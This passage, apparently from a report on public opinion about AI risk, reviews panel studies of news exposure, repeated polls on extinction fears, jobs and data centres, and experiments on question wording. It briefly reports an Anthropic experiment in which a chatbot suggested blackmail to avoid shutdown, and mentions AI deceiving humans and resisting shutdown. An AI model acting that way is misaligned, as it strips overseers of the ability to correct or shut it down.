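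A panel survey, which interviews the same people several times, can separate some of these explanations. Researchers can compare two people who were equally worried in January, one of whom reads far more AI news, and see whether the heavy reader is more worried by April. If news and worry are linked only because worried people seek out news, the two should still be about equally worried. A panel cannot rule out every other cause, since the heavy reader's employer might have brought in a chatbot in February. Experiments avoid that problem because researchers choose at random who sees a text, but they usually measure the effect of a single reading rather than months of news.

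### A Dutch panel during ChatGPT's first year

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, followed a panel in the Netherlands and analysed the news that its members were likely to have seen. They first asked 2,216 adults from an online research panel how many days a week they read each of the main Dutch newspapers and news sites. In four further waves between January and October 2023, they asked respondents whether they had heard of ChatGPT and, if so, how much it would affect society and whether it would make society better or worse. After quality checks and dropouts, 1,212 respondents remained in the first of these four waves and 750 in the last.

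They also collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT over the same ten months. Software found each sentence that named ChatGPT, translated it into English and labelled it positive, neutral or negative. On a test set of 100 sentences, its labels agreed fairly well with a human coder's (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1.

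To link the two sets of data, the researchers estimated how much ChatGPT news of each kind a person had probably seen in the four weeks before each wave:

exposure = sum over all outlets of (days read per week × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone)

Suppose a woman reads one newspaper six days a week and another two days a week. The first has published ten articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of −0.2, and the second five with an average tone of 0.1. Her score is 6 × 10 × (−0.2) + 2 × 5 × 0.1, or −11. A man who reads only the second newspaper, seven days a week, scores 7 × 5 × 0.1, or 3.5. If negative news makes people more negative, her opinion of ChatGPT should fall relative to his.

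News helped people find out about ChatGPT. Awareness rose from 56% in the first of the four waves to 88% in the last, and people who had seen more coverage learned of it sooner. In the researchers' model, 54% of people with high exposure who had not yet heard of it would do so by the next wave, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

News had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. The researchers compared people who had given the same answer in the previous survey wave, and allowed for age, education, television news, social media use and general optimism about technology. A sizeable increase in exposure to negative news, of one standard deviation, went with a change of −0.01 standard deviations in people's views, with a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way. This rules out a large effect but not a small one that builds up over years.

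Neither the newspaper coverage nor the public showed signs of growing panic. The articles' average tone stayed level, and the share of negative sentences fell. Survey respondents rated whether ChatGPT would make society worse (1) or better (7). Their average answer fell from 3.58 to 3.32 in the spring and was back at 3.59 by the autumn, so they were slightly pessimistic throughout, but no more so at the end than at the start. The spring dip is hard to interpret because the question went only to people who had heard of ChatGPT, and that group was growing.

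Dubèl and colleagues point out that they found no panic, so they could not test whether the press drives one. They suggest that journalists may have learned to report on new technology more calmly, or that a panic may come later, once many children use chatbots. Their exposure scores are rough, because they asked about reading habits only once and a subscriber may skip every article about AI. They did not analyse television programmes, so their result does not contradict the American finding about television. It also does not cover extinction, because they asked only about ChatGPT's effect on society.

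The method would also miss the effect of a story that reached everyone, including people who heard about it from a colleague, because it compares people who read a lot of coverage with people who read little. Such an effect should still have shown up as a general drop in opinion, but there was none between January and October.

The Dutch questions may have missed an earlier drop, because they began about two months after ChatGPT's launch. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a Swiss study with surveys in 2022 and 2023, found that people had become less willing to accept AI and more insistent on human control. The Swiss researchers note that media coverage grew over the period and think it probably played a major part. But they did not measure which coverage their respondents had seen, and ChatGPT's arrival may itself have affected respondents' views.

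### Coverage and opinion over longer periods

A proper test of the first link, between news coverage and public concern, would track the amount of both month by month in one country, for long enough to see which moved first. The closest study from 2026 is a commercial one by CARMA, a media intelligence firm. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* reports that public trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. Over the same period, what the firm calls "trust signals" in the media fell from 35% to 26%.

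The rise in trust suggests that sceptical coverage does not reliably make people more afraid. But CARMA compared only two years, and it measured the tone of coverage rather than the amount. The 2026 articles came from 45 markets and the survey respondents from 19 countries, so many articles came from places where nobody was surveyed. Trust might also have risen for a reason unrelated to the news, such as more people finding AI useful at work, and it might have risen further without the sceptical coverage.

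Trippenbach and colleagues considered public interest in regulation rather than trust. They found little strong evidence that this interest had grown in response to the prominent warnings in the news since ChatGPT's launch. The finding suited their argument that campaigners should talk less about extinction, but it agrees with the Dutch result.

### Paid online creators

Some campaigners now pay online creators to cover AI risk, which lets them reach the public without going through a newspaper editor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, includes figures from ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make in 2025 drew 1.6 million. An episode it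 sponsored on the popular science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects since 2025 and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

These figures show that sponsorship buys a large audience, but not how many different people watched, how long they watched or which country they live in. If half of the 1.6 million views ended within the first minute, and half of the rest came from people who already agreed with the video, that would leave 400,000 views, spread across the world, that could have changed someone's mind, and there is no evidence that any of them did. SciShow also has a large regular audience, many of whom might have watched an episode on any topic.

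View counts can depend heavily on the title. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about a video of his that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz found a detail in the research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video then reached 10 million views. The view count does not show whether the video made viewers more worried about AI.

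Some sponsored videos leave out part of the campaigners' message. These videos discuss how fast AI is improving, or odd behaviour in existing systems, without mentioning extinction. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us, though he takes the opposing view seriously.

The growth of this channel limits what the newspaper studies can establish. Allaham and colleagues counted articles on news sites, so people who get most of their information from YouTube may see far more about extinction than the study's figure of 7.2% suggests. The Dutch researchers asked people how often they used YouTube but did not record what they watched. To find out whether sponsored videos change opinions, researchers would need to survey a YouTube channel's subscribers before and after such a video appeared, and compare them with similar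 people who had not seen it.

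## Repeated surveys of attitudes to AI risk

To check whether alarming news makes the public more worried, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after it. Reuters and the pollster Ipsos asked Americans in August 2025 and again in October 2026 whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Between the two polls, news outlets reported on AI agents hacking into company networks and on researchers who feared for humanity's survival. In October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could pose this danger, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA.

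The second poll ran for six days, ending on 5 October, and covered 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. The first covered 4,446 adults, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). Each poll has a margin of error of about 2 points, and a comparison between them has a margin of about 3 points, so they could have missed a small rise. The share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes did rise, from 49% to 57%.

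With only two readings, nobody can tell what happened during the 14 months between them. Worry about humanity's future could have fallen and then recovered, as it did in a series with more readings.

### General concern and fear of extinction

Comparable survey series are rare, as Our World in Data notes, because most pollsters ask their questions only once. One of the longest appears in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked American adults every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

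Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Over the same period, the "equally" group shrank by 10 points and the "more excited" group by 5, which suggests that many of the newly concerned previously had mixed feelings.

A second survey supports the timing. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, asked 1,232 American adults in late 2021 and 1,169 others in April and May 2023 the same questions. People felt significantly more threatened by AI in the second round. But Americans gained access to the chatbot and saw news about it at almost the same time, so neither survey shows which caused the concern.

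YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. YouGov recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, and YouGov (2026) reported 45% in a survey that ended on 2 April. Comparing only the first and last figures would miss the fall and recovery between them.

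The results are not perfectly comparable, partly because the question was the last of three in the 2023 poll but followed a long list of questions about AI's possible harms in 2026. The later samples are much smaller, at about 1,100 people each. Two surveys of that size can differ by five or six points by chance, so the rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 is only just large enough to take seriously. The fall after 2023 and the recovery by 2026 are more certain.

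A yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup found a similar dip. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Polls therefore give some support to Weiss-Blatt's claim at the end of 2024 that the panic had peaked and fallen, but the fall now looks more like a pause than the end of the panic. Pew's series has no dip, perhaps because its question is about AI in daily life and asks people to weigh concern against excitement.

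Other measures show general opinion of AI worsening from late 2024. The share of Americans who told YouGov they expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reported that negative views in YouGov's polling had reached just over 50%, up from 34% three years earlier. YouGov's 34% figure was less than 18 months old at the time, so Axios either used a different question or had the date wrong.

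Pew's latest survey, which ended on 28 June 2026, and YouGov's latest reading on extinction were both too early to capture any effect of that summer's news about AI agents. The Reuters/Ipsos question was asked late enough, and the share of worried voters did not rise much. That counts against the critics' loop, at least for fear of losing control of AI, although the share was already high in 2025 and had less room to grow.

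### Jobs, the environment and data centres

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that the share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

Polls differ on whether workers have become more worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers polled by Gallup worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share worried that AI could do so rose from 21% to 30%, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). YouGov asks whether workers are concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut because of AI, and the share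 who are stayed between 34% and 36% for nearly three years from July 2023.

The wording may explain the difference. YouGov's total would already have included a designer who feared shorter hours in 2023. If she now fears losing her job, she has become more worried without changing YouGov's figure.

Answers to another YouGov question show why a single change between surveys may be unreliable. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026. YouGov asks only employed people this question, roughly 500 of them in the 2026 survey, so the sampling error is larger than usual. It's hard to think of an event that would have reassured so many workers and then alarmed them again.

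Democrats have become more concerned about AI's effect on the environment. In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC published on 16 September 2026, about two-thirds of them were extremely or very concerned about it, up from about half in 2025, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported.

The fastest change in any of these series was in attitudes to data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. The share who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI's effect on the United States to be negative fell from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

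| Question | Source | Dates and values |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (registered voters) | Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | Aug 2025: roughly the same as 2026; Oct 2026: 62% |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (registered voters) | Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | Aug 2025: 49%; Oct 2026: 57% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 2021: 37%; 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50%; 2026: 52% |
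| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | Apr 2023: 46%; Dec 2024: 36%; Mar 2025: 37%; Jun 2025: 43%; Apr 2026: 45% |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov | Dec 2024: 34%; Mar 2025: 40%; Apr 2025: 41%; Jun 2025: 47%; Apr 2026: 46% |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; 2026: 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac, in Newsmax | Apr 2025: 44%; Mar 2026: 55% |
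| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 2024: 64%; 2026: 71% |
| Concerned about losing job, hours or pay to AI (workers) | YouGov | Jul 2023: 35%; Mar 2024: 35%; Aug 2024: 34%; Jun 2025: 35%; Apr 2026: 36% |
| Technology could make own job obsolete (workers) | Saad | 2025: 20%; 2026: 27% |
| Highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment (Democrats) | AP-NORC, in Common Dreams | 2025: about half; Sep 2026: about two-thirds |
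| Oppose new data centres in own area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026: 49%; Jun–Jul 2026: 61% |

Some of the sharpest rises involve things people can see near home, such as a building site or an employer cutting staff. People may have learned of these from the news or from their own surroundings, and none of these surveys asked which.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Several organisations published polls on AI risk within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2026. The organisations used different questions, and most gave no earlier figure for comparison.

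In Politico's poll, also published on 16 September, 63% of Americans rated the risk that AI could wipe out human society somewhere between "moderate" and "certain", according to Common Dreams. In the same poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models, 31% favoured continuing, and about a fifth chose neither. Common Dreams does not give the sample size or interview dates.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, carried out on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI development completely. They preferred to slow it down.

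In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* also reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The article does not give the poll's sample size or dates.

An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos produced a much lower figure on extinction. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

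These polls measured different things, so the differences between their results don't show that fear of extinction rose and then fell. Politico's 63% in September includes people who see a moderate risk, while ABC's 33% in October leaves them out. Both figures would be correct if 33% of Americans thought the risk was high and another 30% thought it was moderate. YouGov's 45% in April measured concern, and a person can think a disaster possible without worrying about it.

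The polls also differ in their samples and in the answers they offered. The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 62% covers registered voters, while the ABC poll covers all adults. YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys, while ABC used an Ipsos panel that recruits its members at random. YouGov offered "not sure" on its extinction question, and 18% chose it. In a poll without that option, some of those people would have had to choose another answer.

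The same problem affects questions about the pace of AI development and about stopping it. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, over 70% said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figure in October was lower, but this doesn't show that Americans had become less concerned. Similarly, 63% of people in the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, while 48% in Politico's poll supported a pause, but the difference is not evidence that support for restrictions has fallen.

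### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

Even when a majority sees AI as a danger, people may vote on other issues. In February 2026, Axios judged that AI was not yet a top issue but was climbing, while affordability and safety dominated the campaigns for that November's midterm elections. By October, Reuters called AI a significant campaign issue. Both are journalists' assessments of the campaigns, and neither measures what voters care about.

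Less than a week before the midterm election, Gallup reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top three priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). AI was not among them.

It is harder to establish how fast AI has risen as a public concern, partly because pollsters measure importance with fixed lists of issues. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) tracks 13 national problems, including inflation and domestic terrorism, but not AI. In April 2026, 73% of Americans called the affordability of healthcare a very big problem, and 36% said the same of unemployment, up from 25% in February 2025. Some of that increase may have come from people worried about AI, but the list doesn't distinguish fear of being replaced by a chatbot from other worries about unemployment, such as factory closures. To measure AI's rise, pollsters would have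 to add it to the list and ask about it every year, or let people name problems in their own words.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters considered AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. These figures cover only threats to workers, so a voter could consider AI a greater threat to them than illegal immigration and still choose a candidate because of immigration.

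Extinction also ranks low among people's worries about AI itself. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 63% were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 54% about loss of privacy and 45% about jobs being replaced. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, almost the same as the 19% in April 2023. A politician who talked about fakes or jobs would therefore address a strong concern of more voters than one who talked about extinction.

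### Party and age

In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to rate AI as a high risk to society. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults and found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two levels on a five-level risk scale.

The polls of autumn 2026 have larger gaps between the parties. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But the CBS News survey from September found that views did not closely follow party, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the question.

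Only repeated questions can show whether the parties are moving apart. The two Annenberg surveys asked three of them:

| Answer | Democrats, spring to summer 2026 | Republicans, spring to summer 2026 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 45% to 41% | 38% to 36% | 7 to 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% to 80% | 53% to 58% | 24 to 22 |
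| Oppose new data centres in own area | 57% to 69% | 39% to 54% | 18 to 15 |

None of the gaps grew. The small declines could be due to chance, because each party's figures come from only 500 to 650 people. On data centres, the two parties moved in the same direction by similar amounts, as one would expect if people were responding to new building projects or to news that reached both sides.

These surveys ended in July, before President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". If voters take cues from political leaders, Republicans should have become less worried afterwards. Two polls suggest that they did, but the pollsters asked different questions of different samples. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told Economist/YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of nine points. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told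 AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Confirming that the parties diverged would require one pollster to ask the same question before and after Trump's remark. AP-NORC's environmental series doesn't allow that comparison either, because Common Dreams reports an earlier figure only for Democrats.

Views now differ more clearly by age on some questions. Pew found that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, but kept rising after that among younger adults. In 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority had been. By then they had caught up with most older groups. Young adults are now more pessimistic than older adults about AI's wider effects. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

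### Does familiarity reduce fear?

Grady and Castro predict that people will fear AI less as they get used to it. Frequent users do have a better opinion of it. In June 2025, about a third of Americans used AI tools at least weekly. Of these users, 51% told YouGov that AI's effect on society would be positive, and 27% that it would be negative. Among all Americans, 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one.

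Between April 2025 and March 2026, however, AI use and concern about AI rose together in Quinnipiac's polls. The share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. This doesn't prove that using AI makes people dislike it. Use may slightly reassure each new user while something else, such as news of job cuts, worries everyone more. But the polls are some evidence against the expectation that concern will fall as AI becomes common.

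The Annenberg surveys suggest that familiarity with AI matters for some worries but hardly at all for others. In the summer of 2026, 29% of heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, expected its overall effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. On education, the figures were 31% and 49%. The two groups barely differed on jobs (57% and 58%) or privacy (69% and 68%), probably because everyday use of a chatbot teaches people little about either.

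The relationship may even reverse for fears of extinction. In YouGov's survey at the end of 2024, 36% of all respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Knowing about AI is different from using it, and some in the second group may have overrated their knowledge. Still, the survey gives some support to Axios' impression that fear is common among those closest to AI.

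Comparing groups of users over time is risky because people change groups. Between spring and summer, the share of non-users in the Annenberg surveys who expected a negative effect rose from 46% to 54%, while among heavy users it fell from 34% to 29%. The gap may have widened because using AI calmed people and avoiding it made them more afraid, or because some people turned against AI and then stopped using it. The surveys counted anyone who had not used AI in the past month as a non-user, and non-users grew from 16% to 21% of the sample. People who quit after turning against AI would have made the non-users more negative and the remaining users more positive, even if using AI had changed nobody's opinion.

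### People who change their minds

Poll results can stay almost the same even when many people change their minds. Suppose 42 of 100 people expect AI to harm the country. Over the next few months, 12 of those 42 stop expecting harm and 10 of the other 58 start to. A pollster would report a fall from 42% to 40%, although 22 people had changed their minds.

Most of the series above cannot detect this, because each survey uses a new sample of the public. Anthis and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken part before. That keeps out people whose earlier interview made them think more about AI, but it also prevents researchers from tracking how any one person's opinion changes.

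Annenberg surveyed 1,241 people twice. Among them, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points (uncertainty range 9.0 to 16.1). Because the same people answered both surveys, the rise can't be due to the second survey reaching more opponents. The share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

Annenberg also compared each person's two answers, given four months apart. The correlation between them, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. Many people therefore changed their answer, even on the question where the overall result hardly changed.

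Some of them had presumably reconsidered. Others may never have had a firm view and chose "somewhat negative" one month and "equal" the next without much thought. Two interviews aren't enough to tell these groups apart, but a third would help. If people are changing their minds, their answers should move further from their first answer with each interview. If their answers only vary around a fixed opinion, the first and third should match about as well as the first and second.

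## Experiments on question wording and framing

People with no settled view of AI can still answer a pollster, and the wording of the question may determine their answer. Researchers measure the effect of wording by asking similar groups about the same subject in different words. In related experiments, they show randomly chosen groups different messages about AI and then ask everyone the same question.

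### How a question can produce its answer

Acquiescence bias is people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose that 20 of every 100 respondents agree with any statement, and the other 80 are evenly divided over whether AI companies should slow down. Then 60 will agree if a pollster asks whether "AI companies should slow down", and 60 will also agree if another asks whether "AI companies should keep up their present pace", so the two pollsters can truthfully report majority agreement with opposite statements.

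A pollster can detect this by giving the opposite statements to random halves of a sample. If A₁ and A₂ are the shares who agree with each statement, and nobody gives a neutral answer, the share who agree with anything is

a = A₁ + A₂ − 1

In the example, that is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A question that presents both positions and asks people to choose one avoids the problem, because it contains no statement to agree with.

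People may also support policies that conflict. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted for the Future of Life Institute and completed on 5 October 2025. Respondents judged several approaches to advanced AI separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. More than a third must have supported both, although one policy lets development continue and the other stops it.

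The overlap is stranger among people who work on AI, 52% of whom supported unrestricted development. The most popular approach in this group was heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Some respondents may have agreed out of habit, while others may not have minded which approach was adopted. The survey is therefore better evidence that Americans want some restriction on AI than that they want any particular restriction.

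Pollsters can also enlarge a group by combining answers. Bryson Gillette asked how companies should develop "superhuman AI", meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, and classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in". That group combined the 30% of respondents who said nobody should ever develop it with those who would accept it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. An engineer who looks forward to superhuman AI and expects it to pass its safety tests could easily choose the second answer, and the firm would then group her with people who want a permanent ban.

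Another question was whether various risks were good or bad reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Two-thirds called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason, but 23% called it a bad one. Some of the 23% presumably thought extinction too unlikely to matter. Others may have lost track of the "not" and clicked "bad" because extinction is bad.

Respondents had already read a description of superhuman AI that said supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. It also said that many AI researchers thought AI could go from matching human experts to far surpassing them within months or weeks. Anyone new to the subject would have answered with these claims in mind. Still, few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so the description didn't convince most of them on that point.

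Of the people in the survey who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% thought possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave people credit for saying that AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who believes those things has a reason to worry, so the scores partly measured worry, and the gap doesn't reliably show that people who know more about AI fear it more.

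### Asking again in different words

In spring 2023, YouGov used three versions of a question to ask Americans about a proposed pause on some kinds of AI research. Across the versions, 58–61% supported the pause and 19–23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that conducts polls, then asked 2,444 American adults a similar question. It estimated that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

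In one version of its question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities worried that such details might hint at the expected answer, so it wrote only that "some" leaders had signed and added that other technology leaders disagreed.

The more neutral wording may explain the lower support, but the evidence is weak. One of YouGov's versions included a short statement of opposition, and 60% of respondents were still in favour, with 21% against. The two pollsters also questioned different people. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, and used a statistical model to adjust its results to the American population. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to randomly assign respondents in one sample to one of the two versions.

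Another question in the same poll shows that results can differ widely even when the wording is very similar. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question three months later and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. That difference is larger than the one over the pause. Opinion may have moved in between, or the two samples may have differed.

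| Subject | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI research | YouGov: 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Federal regulator like the FDA | Monmouth: 55% in favour, 41% opposed | 70% in favour, 21% opposed |
| Effect of AI overall | Monmouth: 9% more good than harm, 41% more harm | 48% more good than harm, 31% more harm |
| Human extinction caused by AI | YouGov, no time limit: 44% very or somewhat likely | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |
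| Worry | YouGov: 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 28% worry a fair amount or more in daily life about AI's negative effects |

How a poll handles people without a firm view can change the headline figure as much as the question's wording does. If Rethink Priorities had offered no neutral or "don't know" answer, and the 24% who chose one had split evenly, support for a pause would have been 63%. If it had excluded those people, support would have been 67%. A newspaper could therefore report that half or two-thirds of Americans wanted a pause, based on the same opinions.

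The Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls differed most on whether AI would do more good or more harm. Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations, which explains part of the gap. Someone who leans slightly towards good will probably choose "equal" if the only other answers are "more good" and "more harm". In Monmouth's poll, 46% expected equal good and harm, compared with 19% in Rethink Priorities' later poll. But even if all 27 points had moved to "more good", that answer would have risen from 9% to only 36%, well short of the 48% Rethink Priorities found. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suggests made people imagine something hostile.

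The pollsters asked different questions about extinction. YouGov asked how concerned people were but gave no time limit, so a respondent could have been thinking of the year 3000. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because people might use it to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. Rethink Priorities separated these meanings by asking how likely extinction was by a certain date and how much people worried from day to day. Most people said they worried little or not at all.

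Fear of AI looks smaller still when people have to compare it with other dangers. Only 4% of Rethink Priorities' American respondents picked AI from a short list as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. For its later *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the think tank gave no list and asked people in Britain to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

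Respondents might also hide a fear that sounds foolish, or claim one because it sounds well informed. Rethink Priorities looked for signs of this by asking people to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Some people may have hidden their fear, or they may have overestimated how worried others were. The answers don't support the idea that people exaggerated their fear to fit in.

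### Making people choose between goals

People who favour regulation in general may change their minds when a question mentions a drawback. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans that worded the argument for beating China to advanced AI in five different ways. A majority rejected the argument each time, according to Vox. In one version, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become even if American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed.

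Five versions of the question are better evidence than one, but a single sponsor commissioned all five, and its director told Vox that AI laboratories were out of step with the public. In the version that Vox describes, the disadvantage falls on American companies. More people might have been willing to accept fast development if the question had been about Chinese military power.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a method that gives a sponsor's phrasing less influence over the results. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare. They then chose between two imaginary plans for regulating AI, shown side by side.

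The researchers varied three features of each plan: whether it put safety or innovation first, whether it gave authority to governments or technology firms, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can work out how much each one affects people's choices. Acquiescence can't produce the result, since there is no statement to agree with.

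People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it put safety first rather than innovation, choosing roughly 56% of safety-first plans and roughly 44% of innovation-first plans. They also favoured government over company control and international over national rules, but these other two features each made a difference of only about three points.

A lead of 56% to 44% is much narrower than 67% to 14%. The two questions were different, but the comparison suggests that a lopsided poll result can reflect only a mild preference. Since the other features mattered so little, many people must have either been nearly indifferent between the plans or chosen quickly.

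The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China, it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves. Respondents across the seven countries were as willing to leave authority in the workplace with firms as with governments.

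People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while those on the political left and right made similar choices. The link with perceived risk fits the critics' loop. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't try to change how risky people thought AI was, so they can't show that frightening news would make people choose stricter rules.

In every American poll described above that asked about a pause, a regulator or limits on AI, more people favoured restriction than opposed it. Changes in wording affected the size of the lead but did not reverse it. Opinions on whether AI does more good than harm and estimates of the chance of extinction are much less stable. A legislator could reasonably rely on polls for the direction of opinion on regulation, but would learn little from a single figure for the share of voters who fear extinction.

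### Whether talk of extinction hides other harms

AlgorithmWatch and others complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits.

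People who read about AI catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In its announcement, the University of Zurich describes this as the first systematic evidence that apocalyptic warnings don't reduce awareness of present threats. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically draw attention away from present problems.

The finding addresses only part of AlgorithmWatch's complaint. Survey respondents can easily worry about both extinction and biased software, but politicians and editors have to leave some topics out. A parliamentary committee that spends its one AI hearing on extinction, for example, has no time left for bias.

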